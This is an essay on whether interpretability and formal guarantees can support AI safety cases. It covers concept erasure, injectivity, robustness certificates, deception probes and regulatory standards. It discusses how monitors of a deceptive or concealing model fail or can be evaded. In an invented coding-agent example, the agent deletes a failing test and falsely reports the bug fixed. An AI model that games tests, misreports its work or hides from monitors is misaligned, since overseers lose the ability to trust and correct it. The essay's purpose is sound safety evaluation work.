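Evidence from direct tests still holds after the revision. If switching off a feature stops the assistant from hiding drug interactions in conversations where nobody told it to hide them, that result doesn't depend on any theory of neurons. Arguments that relied on the earlier theory lose support. For example, if the developer defended the autoencoder's errors as unavoidable when reading a tangled network, a reviewer can now ask why the developer didn't examine the neurons as well.

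Switching to neurons would remove one bridging premise. Neurons are part of the deployed model, so nobody has to show that a second network closely reproduces the model's activations, which Ladner and Althoff had difficulty certifying. The developer would still have to test the neurons' labels, and might not get a better alarm. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, neurons chosen without training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

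The new picture is much less useful for showing that something is absent. A model with a million neurons has two million poles. If 2–4% of them are unexplained, that is 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and a mechanism for hiding risks could use just a handful. It could also consist of neurons that each have an innocent label, since a clear description of each neuron doesn't show what they do together.

### Two findings that held up

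Makelov and colleagues also describe a successful search for the order of the names in the residual stream, where an earlier team had worked out by hand that the model carries this information. They found a single direction there, and the results of further experiments on how the model uses it matched the earlier account.

The other finding is that MLP neurons are sparse. Arora and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues, and inneratom-ai studied this separately, using different methods and many models. Inneratom-ai set out to challenge Goodfire's conclusion and corrected the headline number, but still found that most neurons could be removed on each token with little loss in performance.

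Both claims were specific enough to fail, and people checked them with methods or models that hadn't been used to produce them, rather than relying on someone's impression that a set of texts looked alike. The pharmacy's developer could set up a similar check for the concealment probe. A second team that had never seen the probe would collect cases of uninstructed concealment from different conversations and look for its own direction. If that direction flagged the same new conversations as the probe, and swapping either one changed whether the assistant disclosed a risk, the label "concealment" would have passed a test it could easily have failed.

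## Is the proved property the one the safety argument needs?

A theorem can be true and still fail to support a safety case if the case needs a different property. This is the specification problem of guaranteed safe AI, applied to a single result. It affects proofs that a model's activations no longer reveal a concept, proofs that activations preserve everything in the prompt, and certificates that small changes to an input won't alter a classifier's answer.

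### Erasing a concept from the activations

Suppose the pharmacy's developer worries that the assistant discloses drug interactions only when it recognises a test. Subtracting a test-awareness direction, as Anthropic did, doesn't guarantee that the remaining activations won't reveal the test in some other way. Concept erasure methods can offer a guarantee. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for changing activations so that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about whether the concept is present. A linear classifier computes a score w·h + b from the activations h.

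A classifier "beats" a constant score if its expected loss is lower than that of the best constant. For losses that are convex in the score, such as squared error, no linear classifier can do this exactly when the average activations are the same with and without the concept. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, a classifier's average loss on test messages is at least the loss at its average score for them, and the same holds for real messages. A linear classifier's average score is its score on the average activations. So if test and real messages have the same average activations, both average scores are the same constant, and the classifier can't do better than that constant. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

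Now take two activations, a and b, that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. A message is a test exactly when a and b differ:

| a, b | Is it a test? | Linear guess: "test" if a + b ≥ 1 | Non-linear score (a − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | No | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 1 | No | Yes | 0 |

The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both tests and real messages, so LEACE's condition already holds and its formula changes nothing. Yet (a − b)² identifies every test. Each MLP block in a language model contains a non-linear step and could compute such a score, so the guarantee covers predictors weaker than the assistant itself. Even the linear guess in the table is right three times out of four, compared with two out of four for a constant guess. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the number of mistakes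 is not a convex loss.

Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover non-linear readers. They cite evidence that networks often encode concepts linearly, but conjecture that hiding a concept from every non-linear reader would damage the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. They also leave open whether a model trained under the linear constraint would learn to encode the concept non-linearly.

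*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that erasing a concept just before a language model's final step does not guarantee that it stays out of the output, as earlier work had suggested it would. The final step computes one linear score for each possible next token, and choosing the highest of more than two scores is a non-linear operation. In the two-bit example, four linear scores are enough to give each combination its own label, and two of those labels mean "test". After gender was removed from BERT's representations of short biographies with a linear method, classifiers with only four to eight labels could recover almost all of it. Those classifiers were trained to reveal gender, so ordinary ones may leak much less, but a language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from.

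### Hidden overall, visible within a group

Belrose and colleagues' own fairness experiment, on the same kind of biographies, shows another gap between the property proved and the one needed. The theorem equalises the average scores of all women and all men, but the fairness measure compares women and men within a profession. A linear classifier predicted each person's profession, and its success rates for women and men in the same profession differed by 19.8 percentage points on average. Erasing gender cut the difference to 8.4 points, but it rose to 15.8 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations.

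*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) explains why this happens. Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. In the hospital data used in the paper, about 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. A score that was 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would average about 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without. Erasure forces the two averages to be equal. A score that still distinguishes collapsed lungs from healthy ones can have equal averages only if it treats images with and without a tube differently within at least one diagnosis group. He and colleagues prove this for linear scores whenever the hidden attribute and the permitted task are associated.

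After erasure, the X-ray data passed two common audits but still revealed who had been treated. The scores below are how often a reader ranked a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe got exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. An attacker who didn't know the diagnosis got 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, which suggested that the representations added nothing. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis got 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis.

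In a larger test with photographs of faces, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. He and colleagues advise anyone who releases such data to rely on linear guarantees only against linear attackers.

Better theorems may close part of the gap. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called protection against non-linear readers "largely an open problem". Since then, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) has proposed a method aimed at such readers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against them by making the erased representation statistically independent of the concept.

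Even complete independence between the erased activations and a concept may not be enough for the safety argument. In an example from He and colleagues, a representation records only whether two independent, evenly split facts differ. Suppose the erased activations record only whether "this is a test" differs from "the customer has logged in". On their own, they reveal nothing about whether this is a test, however powerful the reader. But an assistant that finds the login status elsewhere in its context can combine the two and recover the answer every time.

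### Different prompts, different activations

A theorem from 2025 seems to offer the opposite assurance, that activations lose nothing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They assume that:

- the model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length
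- its components are real-analytic, meaning smooth enough that a power series describes them near every point
- the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian
- training takes a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1

For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last-token activations, so random initial weights also do this with probability one. A training step almost never maps a region with volume to one without, so the trained weights also keep the two activations distinct with probability one.

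Their experiments are consistent with this. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two with the same activations in any model they tested. They also reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations at every token of one layer.

If the pharmacy chain stored activations instead of messages and claimed that it kept no customer's words, the result would be a strong defeater for that privacy claim. For monitoring, the result means that if a probe fails to detect something in the prompt, the failure isn't due to information missing from the activations.

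Nikolaou and colleagues go further and conclude that their result gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". That conclusion is too strong. The theorem also holds after zero training steps, so it is as true of a random model as of a trained one. Sutter and colleagues assumed a very similar property when they proved that, with a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The property is therefore compatible with misleading explanations as well as good ones.

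A monitor also gains no information about the prompt beyond what it could get by reading the prompt. Preserving every detail of the prompt doesn't make those details easy to read, just as few people can read a well-encrypted message. The developer needs to know whether the assistant is hiding a risk, but the theorem doesn't show that any available probe can detect this, or that the assistant uses the information a probe finds.

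Both theorems can apply to the same activations. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes a single direction out of hundreds or thousands. This would make two prompts' activations identical only if they differed solely along that direction, which is very unlikely. So the erased activations probably still identify the whole prompt, including any part that reveals it is a test, even though no linear classifier can predict whether it is a test better than a constant guess. A safety case could therefore fairly summarize one true theorem as showing that the information is gone, or the other as showing that it is all there, but either summary would mislead unless the safety case also specified what kind of method is used to extract the information.

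The injectivity theorem also concerns exact real numbers, but computers store activations at finite precision. Suppose a model has 4,096 activations at the last token, each stored in 16 bits. That allows at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with full-precision or 8-bit activations, but a modest number with 4-bit activations. Collisions at ordinary precision may never matter in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

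### Certificates for the wrong kind of change

Suppose customers can also send the assistant photographs of tablets to identify. A robustness certificate for a photograph guarantees that every image within a certain distance of it would get the same label. For instance, the certificate might cover every image in which each pixel changes by less than 1%. It doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

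In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images by more than the certified distance, but in smooth ways that still looked natural to people. The classifiers gave the altered images wrong labels and certified those labels. Every certificate remained "technically correct", because all the images near each altered image got the same wrong label.

The certificates for altered images were often stronger than those for untouched images. For one type of certified classifier, tested on a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10, the average certified distance was larger for altered images at all four settings, for example 0.65 against 0.47. On the larger ImageNet photographs, it was larger at only one of three settings. For another type, at the stricter of two distances a certificate had to cover, nine small networks on average gave a certified wrong label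 to 33% of altered images and a certified right label to 28% of untouched ones. A reviewer who took a certificate as a sign that the tablet's label was correct would be relying on a property nobody had proved.

### Certificates for a different machine

Hatfield-Dodds complains that proofs about exact numbers don't apply to the actual program, and experiments support this complaint. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

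In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested two image classifiers and a verifier meant to determine, for any given image, whether a small change could alter the label. They ran each classifier with five standard implementations of the same arithmetic. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that broke a guarantee the verifier had issued, and every implementation had some failures. They had picked images at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so this isn't the failure rate for ordinary images. A second verifier, which uses looser bounds, certified none of the edge cases they tried, because those bounds left room for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could still defeat it when they designed the network themselves.

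Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network as a mathematical function, and practically sound if they hold for what the deployed computer calculates. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine, including one that classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another network's accuracy on a graphics processor switched between the same two figures depending on whether it received images one at a time or in batches of ten.

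They then tried eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on four such networks. Each verifier missed at least two. No one has shown that ordinary training produces networks like these, so the result matters most to a developer who gets a model from someone else or has reason to suspect sabotage.

### Which bridging premise failed

The cases fall under the four bridging premises of the pharmacy example:

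| Premise | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| The covered inputs include those met in use | Ghiasi and colleagues' altered images lay outside the certified distance, and linear attackers did slightly better than guessing on images not used to fit the eraser |
| The property means what its label suggests | "Erased" meant erased for linear classifiers, and "lossless" didn't mean readable |
| The deployed system is the one analysed | Verifiers covered exact arithmetic, or the wrong kind of rounding |
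| The property makes harm unlikely | A classifier that used gender-erased data still treated women and men in the same profession differently |

More mathematics can repair some of these failures. A verifier can account for rounding, and a certificate can cover stronger readers and more kinds of change, though someone has to think of those changes first. Mathematics can't settle whether the harm is revealing a chest tube at all or revealing it to someone who already knows the diagnosis. The hospital has to decide that before anyone can choose the right theorem.

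### When a narrow guarantee is enough

Defenders of these results can reply that a narrow guarantee still removes one way to fail, and the evidence on linear erasure suggests that this failure can be important. When Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69, so the model had evidently been relying on the linear part-of-speech information.

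The reply is strongest when the theorem covers the kind of classifier used in the safety case. Suppose the pharmacy uses a linear yes-or-no rule on erased activations to decide which customers to refer to a pharmacist, and half the customers are women. Ravfogel and colleagues' theorem implies that if no linear classifier can guess a customer's sex from those activations with more than 51% accuracy, the rule's referral rates for women and men differ by at most two percentage points. The safety case can rely on that bound for a claim about overall referral rates, but not for a claim about women and men with the same symptoms.

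The developer also has to establish the 51% figure, which LEACE's guarantee doesn't supply. In the two-bit example, LEACE's condition holds perfectly, yet the linear guess flags every test and only half of the real messages.

How much risk a narrow guarantee removes depends on whether failures are accidental. If slight camera noise causes six in ten tablet misidentifications, a certificate that covers such noise could prevent most of the errors. But an attacker who can't use small pixel changes will use larger ones, and a model that training rewards for hiding something may hide it in a form the theorem doesn't cover. In both cases, the developer can count the guarantee as reducing risk only if other parts of the safety case address the methods the guarantee doesn't rule out.

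Rounding is the easiest of these gaps to close. Szász and colleagues expect a verifier's bounds to hold in practice if the machine always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier accounts for that order and the machine's rounding. This would be hard to ensure for a public chatbot that runs on many types of processor. The pharmacy's kiosk could meet the condition by running on one fixed processor, with fixed software, and answering one customer at a time.

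## What to ask of a formal claim before relying on it

In most of these failures the mathematics was right, and somebody could have found the gap earlier by asking what the theorem covered. In 2026 researchers proposed several standards that provide such questions. They wrote these standards for research papers, so a reviewer of a safety case has to add a few more questions.

### What the published standards share

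The common demand is that a claim be able to fail. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three conditions. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, even on different inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in new situations.

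Their main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose masculine forms. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be labeled a doctor detector or a man detector. Only the first label would mean that the model infers sex from profession. To choose between them, researchers need sentences about female doctors, which should activate a doctor detector but not a man detector.

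Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by judgement rather than measurement, and none meets all three conditions. Probes come closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit a contrary result. The lookup table that matched a memorising network to any algorithm fails this test badly.

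Barez and colleagues turn similar demands into measurements. They assess a finding on five dimensions: whether the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the finding explains, whether it holds across new seeds and rewordings, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model. Necessity, for example, is the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers disable a component. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, but only 20% with a circuit disabled, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Researchers should compare this with the figure for random components of the same size. Barez and colleagues concede that the passing thresholds for these scores may have no theoretical basis.

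They also warn about false confidence. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. There could still be one in the other 70%, so the team should report which computations it examined instead of claiming that no such circuit exists. Even if a circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the model and the team would have noticed any in the part it examined, this result would only lower a 5% initial probability of such a circuit to about 3.6%.

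That calculation works only if coverage can be measured, which is doubtful. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 conference paper, sets out eight requirements for auditing a model's internals. For example, domain experts must define the safety property, technical auditors must locate and validate the relevant circuits, and someone must check that corrections last and have no side effects. According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements: locating circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully into experts' concepts with a figure for coverage.

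Joshi and colleagues focus on wording, and want researchers to state the exact quantity they measured, the changes they made to the model, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish between. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure is uncertain, as estimates from seven language models that classified the same claims ranged from 34% to 66%. The study also treats the word "encodes" inconsistently, as a claim about mechanism in its coding guide but about association in its checklist.

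A developer can also get a favourable result by choosing among reasonable analyses. Under the protocol in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the developer lists every analysis a competent person could defend, runs them all, and reports the largest share that reach the same conclusion. With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% must agree. Regulators wouldn't have to decide which analysis was right. So far, the evidence for the protocol comes from one model and one task.

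Findings also need revisiting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss two contradictory explanations of one model, both of which a third team later found to be incomplete. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a shared platform where researchers could track and revise such claims across papers.

These standards leave gaps for a safety case. Lee and colleagues set no thresholds. A claim could score well on all five of Barez and colleagues' dimensions and still concern a property unrelated to harm. Joshi and colleagues' checklist makes a claim precise but does not ensure that it is relevant. The abstract of *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* puts the safety property first, but mentions neither random baselines nor rival explanations. Lee's conditions, Barez's framework and Joshi's checklist do not require a developer to show that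 the system analysed is the one deployed, or to work out what the safety case would lose without the claim.

### Do regulators ask for white-box evidence?

Laws and guidelines apparently do not yet require formal guarantees about model internals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, inventoried 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. They discuss seven closely, including Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. In all seven, the accepted evidence consists of behavioural tests, usually with documents. They checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, so they could have missed a requirement.

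Article 14 of the AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be. A saliency map would meet the requirement, although such maps can look plausible even on a network with random weights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves more room for evidence about model internals. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", and the chapter describes model evaluations as "a range of methods". If inspecting activations became the state of the art, that wording could cover it without an amendment. An encyclopedia article,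 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission's power to request access to models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Officials with access could look inside a model, but access alone would not require developers to submit findings about its internals.

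Since a deceptive model could pass any number of behavioural tests, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of white-box evidence. A developer would make a narrow claim, such as that a model refuses to help make bioweapons, and support it with a probe, an experiment that disables components, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publish the outcome even if the claim failed. The probe would have to rank a positive case above a negative one at least 95% of the time.

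They think probes and small interventions could work this way now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet on the largest models. They take most seriously the objection that the trial would only make weak evidence look scientific. They reply that three different kinds of evidence are harder to game than one, and that regulators should narrow the claims they demand if the trial fails. A voluntary trial seems the right scale, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists verifying the absence of specific harmful mechanisms as an open question.

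### An invented claim

The developer, the claim and the test results in this example are invented. A software company wants a coding agent to fix bugs in its products. The agent can submit a change only when all the automated tests pass, and an engineer reads the agent's summary before approving the change. The safety case includes the subclaim that the agent doesn't deceive engineers in these summaries. To support this subclaim, the developer offers a formal claim that, for every input in set X, activation along the deception direction stays below t.

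Each input is the log of one task, followed by a request for a summary. The developer reads the activation at the last token, just before the agent starts to write. X contains 200,000 tasks from the past year, which the agent repeated in a sandbox and finished with all tests passing. The direction comes from a linear probe trained on honest and deceptive summaries. On a scale where honest training summaries average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, t is 4.9 and the highest score in X is 4.7. The developer proved the claim by running every input in X.

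After considering everything else in the safety case, a reviewer still sees a 10% chance that the agent deceives engineers in at least one task in 1,000.

### What would refute it?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates claims that mathematics can disprove from claims that need experiments or user studies. The formal claim is of the first kind, and one input in X with a score of 4.9 or more would refute it. But the developer must have fixed the threshold t beforehand, because the claim is true for any direction and any finite set of inputs if the threshold is high enough.

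The developer fixed t beforehand, at a level that honest agents should rarely reach. If honest agents' scores follow a bell curve, about one in 2 million exceeds 4.9, so an honest agent has a 91% chance of staying below it on all 200,000 inputs.

This stricter threshold makes the probe miss more deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If this probe catches 95% with the same 1% error rate, its threshold is 2.3, and deceptive summaries average about 4.0, assuming their scores are as spread out as those of honest summaries. With the threshold at 4.9, the probe would catch only 18% of them. An agent that deceived engineers in 200 of the 200,000 tasks would still almost certainly cross the threshold at least once, provided its deceptions resembled those in the training data.

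The label "deception" needs to be tested by experiment. If summaries that engineers know to be deceptive score low, that would count against the label. The developer predicts that at least 90 of 100 new deceptive summaries will score above 2.3.

### Would a random network pass?

The reviewer asks for the same analysis on 20 copies of the agent with random weights, with a newly trained probe and a new threshold for each. The claim holds for 19 of them, so low scores alone are not evidence of anything the agent has learned.

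The probes' accuracy is more worrying. The real probe ranks a deceptive summary above an honest one more than 99% of the time, but the probes on random copies do so 96% of the time, so the real probe may be detecting little more than the words in the log.

### How far is X from real use?

In a month's trial, the agent completes 5,000 new tasks. Every log is new, so none of the inputs is in X and the proof doesn't cover them. The developer has to treat X as a sample. If new inputs come from the same source, finding no score above t among the 200,000 inputs in X gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5 in 100,000 new inputs will score above t.

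The agent might have recognised the sandbox, but its scores on 4,400 of the trial tasks look the same as those in X. The other 600 tasks (12%) involve customers' code, which X doesn't include. Three of these 600 score above t.

### Does the direction mean deception?

Every deceptive summary in the training data concealed a failed test, and every honest one described a task in which all the tests passed. As with the translation neuron, two labels fit. The reviewer asks for 100 new summaries of each of four kinds:

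| Average score | A test failed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest summary | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Deceptive summary | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The direction mostly tracks failed tests. For each of the 100 summaries in the bottom right cell, the agent had deleted a test that its change would have failed, then reported that the fault was fixed. Only 2 of these summaries score above 2.3. All the tests passed in every task in X, so the scores there were bound to be low. The three high scores on customers' code came from logs that quoted old failure messages.

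An intervention supports the same conclusion. In staged tasks, agents trained to deceive lie 40% of the time, and 39% of the time when the developer removes the direction from their activations. Removing a random direction has the same effect.

Some of the published checks would have missed this flaw in the data. The developer lists 60 defensible combinations of layer, token position and training method, and 57 support the claim because all 60 use the same flawed data. The probe would also meet Seth and Sankarapu's 95% threshold if the verifier's test cases had the same flaw. The intervention they require would have revealed the problem.

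### Who checked the deployed code?

The researchers ran the inputs in X on their own software with 16-bit weights, but the company will use different software and 8-bit weights. When an engineer runs 2,000 of the inputs both ways, the scores differ by up to 0.6. The highest score in X was only 0.2 below t, so the claim may be false for the version the company deploys.

### What would the safety case lose without it?

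To test whether the claim distinguishes honest agents from deceptive ones, the developer trains 20 honest agents and 20 that deceive engineers in about one task in 1,000, using methods that the probe's designers don't know. The claim holds for 18 of the honest agents and 17 of the deceptive ones. By Bayes' rule, it lowers the reviewer's probability that the agent under review is deceptive only from 10% to 9.5%, so removing it would barely weaken the safety case.

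The developer then trains a new probe on all four kinds of summary and sets t by the same rule as before. The company restricts the agent to its own code for now. A second team runs all of X on the production version and records a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that anyone can check which version it tested.

| Check | As it stands | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive summaries with passing tests that score above 2.3 | 2 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
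| Correct rankings by probes on random copies | 96% | 58% |
| Real tasks of a kind missing from X | 12% | Under 1% |
| Lying in staged tasks after removing the direction (40% before) | 39% | 14% |
| Highest score in X on the production version | Unknown | 4.3 |
| Deceptive agents for which the claim holds | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Honest agents for which the claim holds | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Reviewer's remaining suspicion | 9.5% | 1.8% |

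As it stands, the claim adds almost nothing to the safety case. The developer can report that 200,000 sandbox tasks produced low scores on a probe that mostly detects failed tests, but shouldn't cite this as evidence of honesty.

The safety case depends on the repaired claim, since removing it would raise the suspicion from 1.8% back to 10%. The reviewer should still treat 1.8% as optimistic. With only 20 deceptive agents tested, the true share of such agents that would pass could be as high as 38%, which would leave the suspicion at 4.5%. Planted deception may also be easier to catch than natural deception.

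The repaired claim can therefore help support the subclaim that this version of the agent, working on the company's own code, deceives engineers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. It can't support a claim about much rarer deception, because an agent that deceived engineers in only 2 of the 200,000 tasks would have about a one in three chance of crossing the threshold. After any retraining, the developer will need to check that the direction still tracks deception and have X run again.
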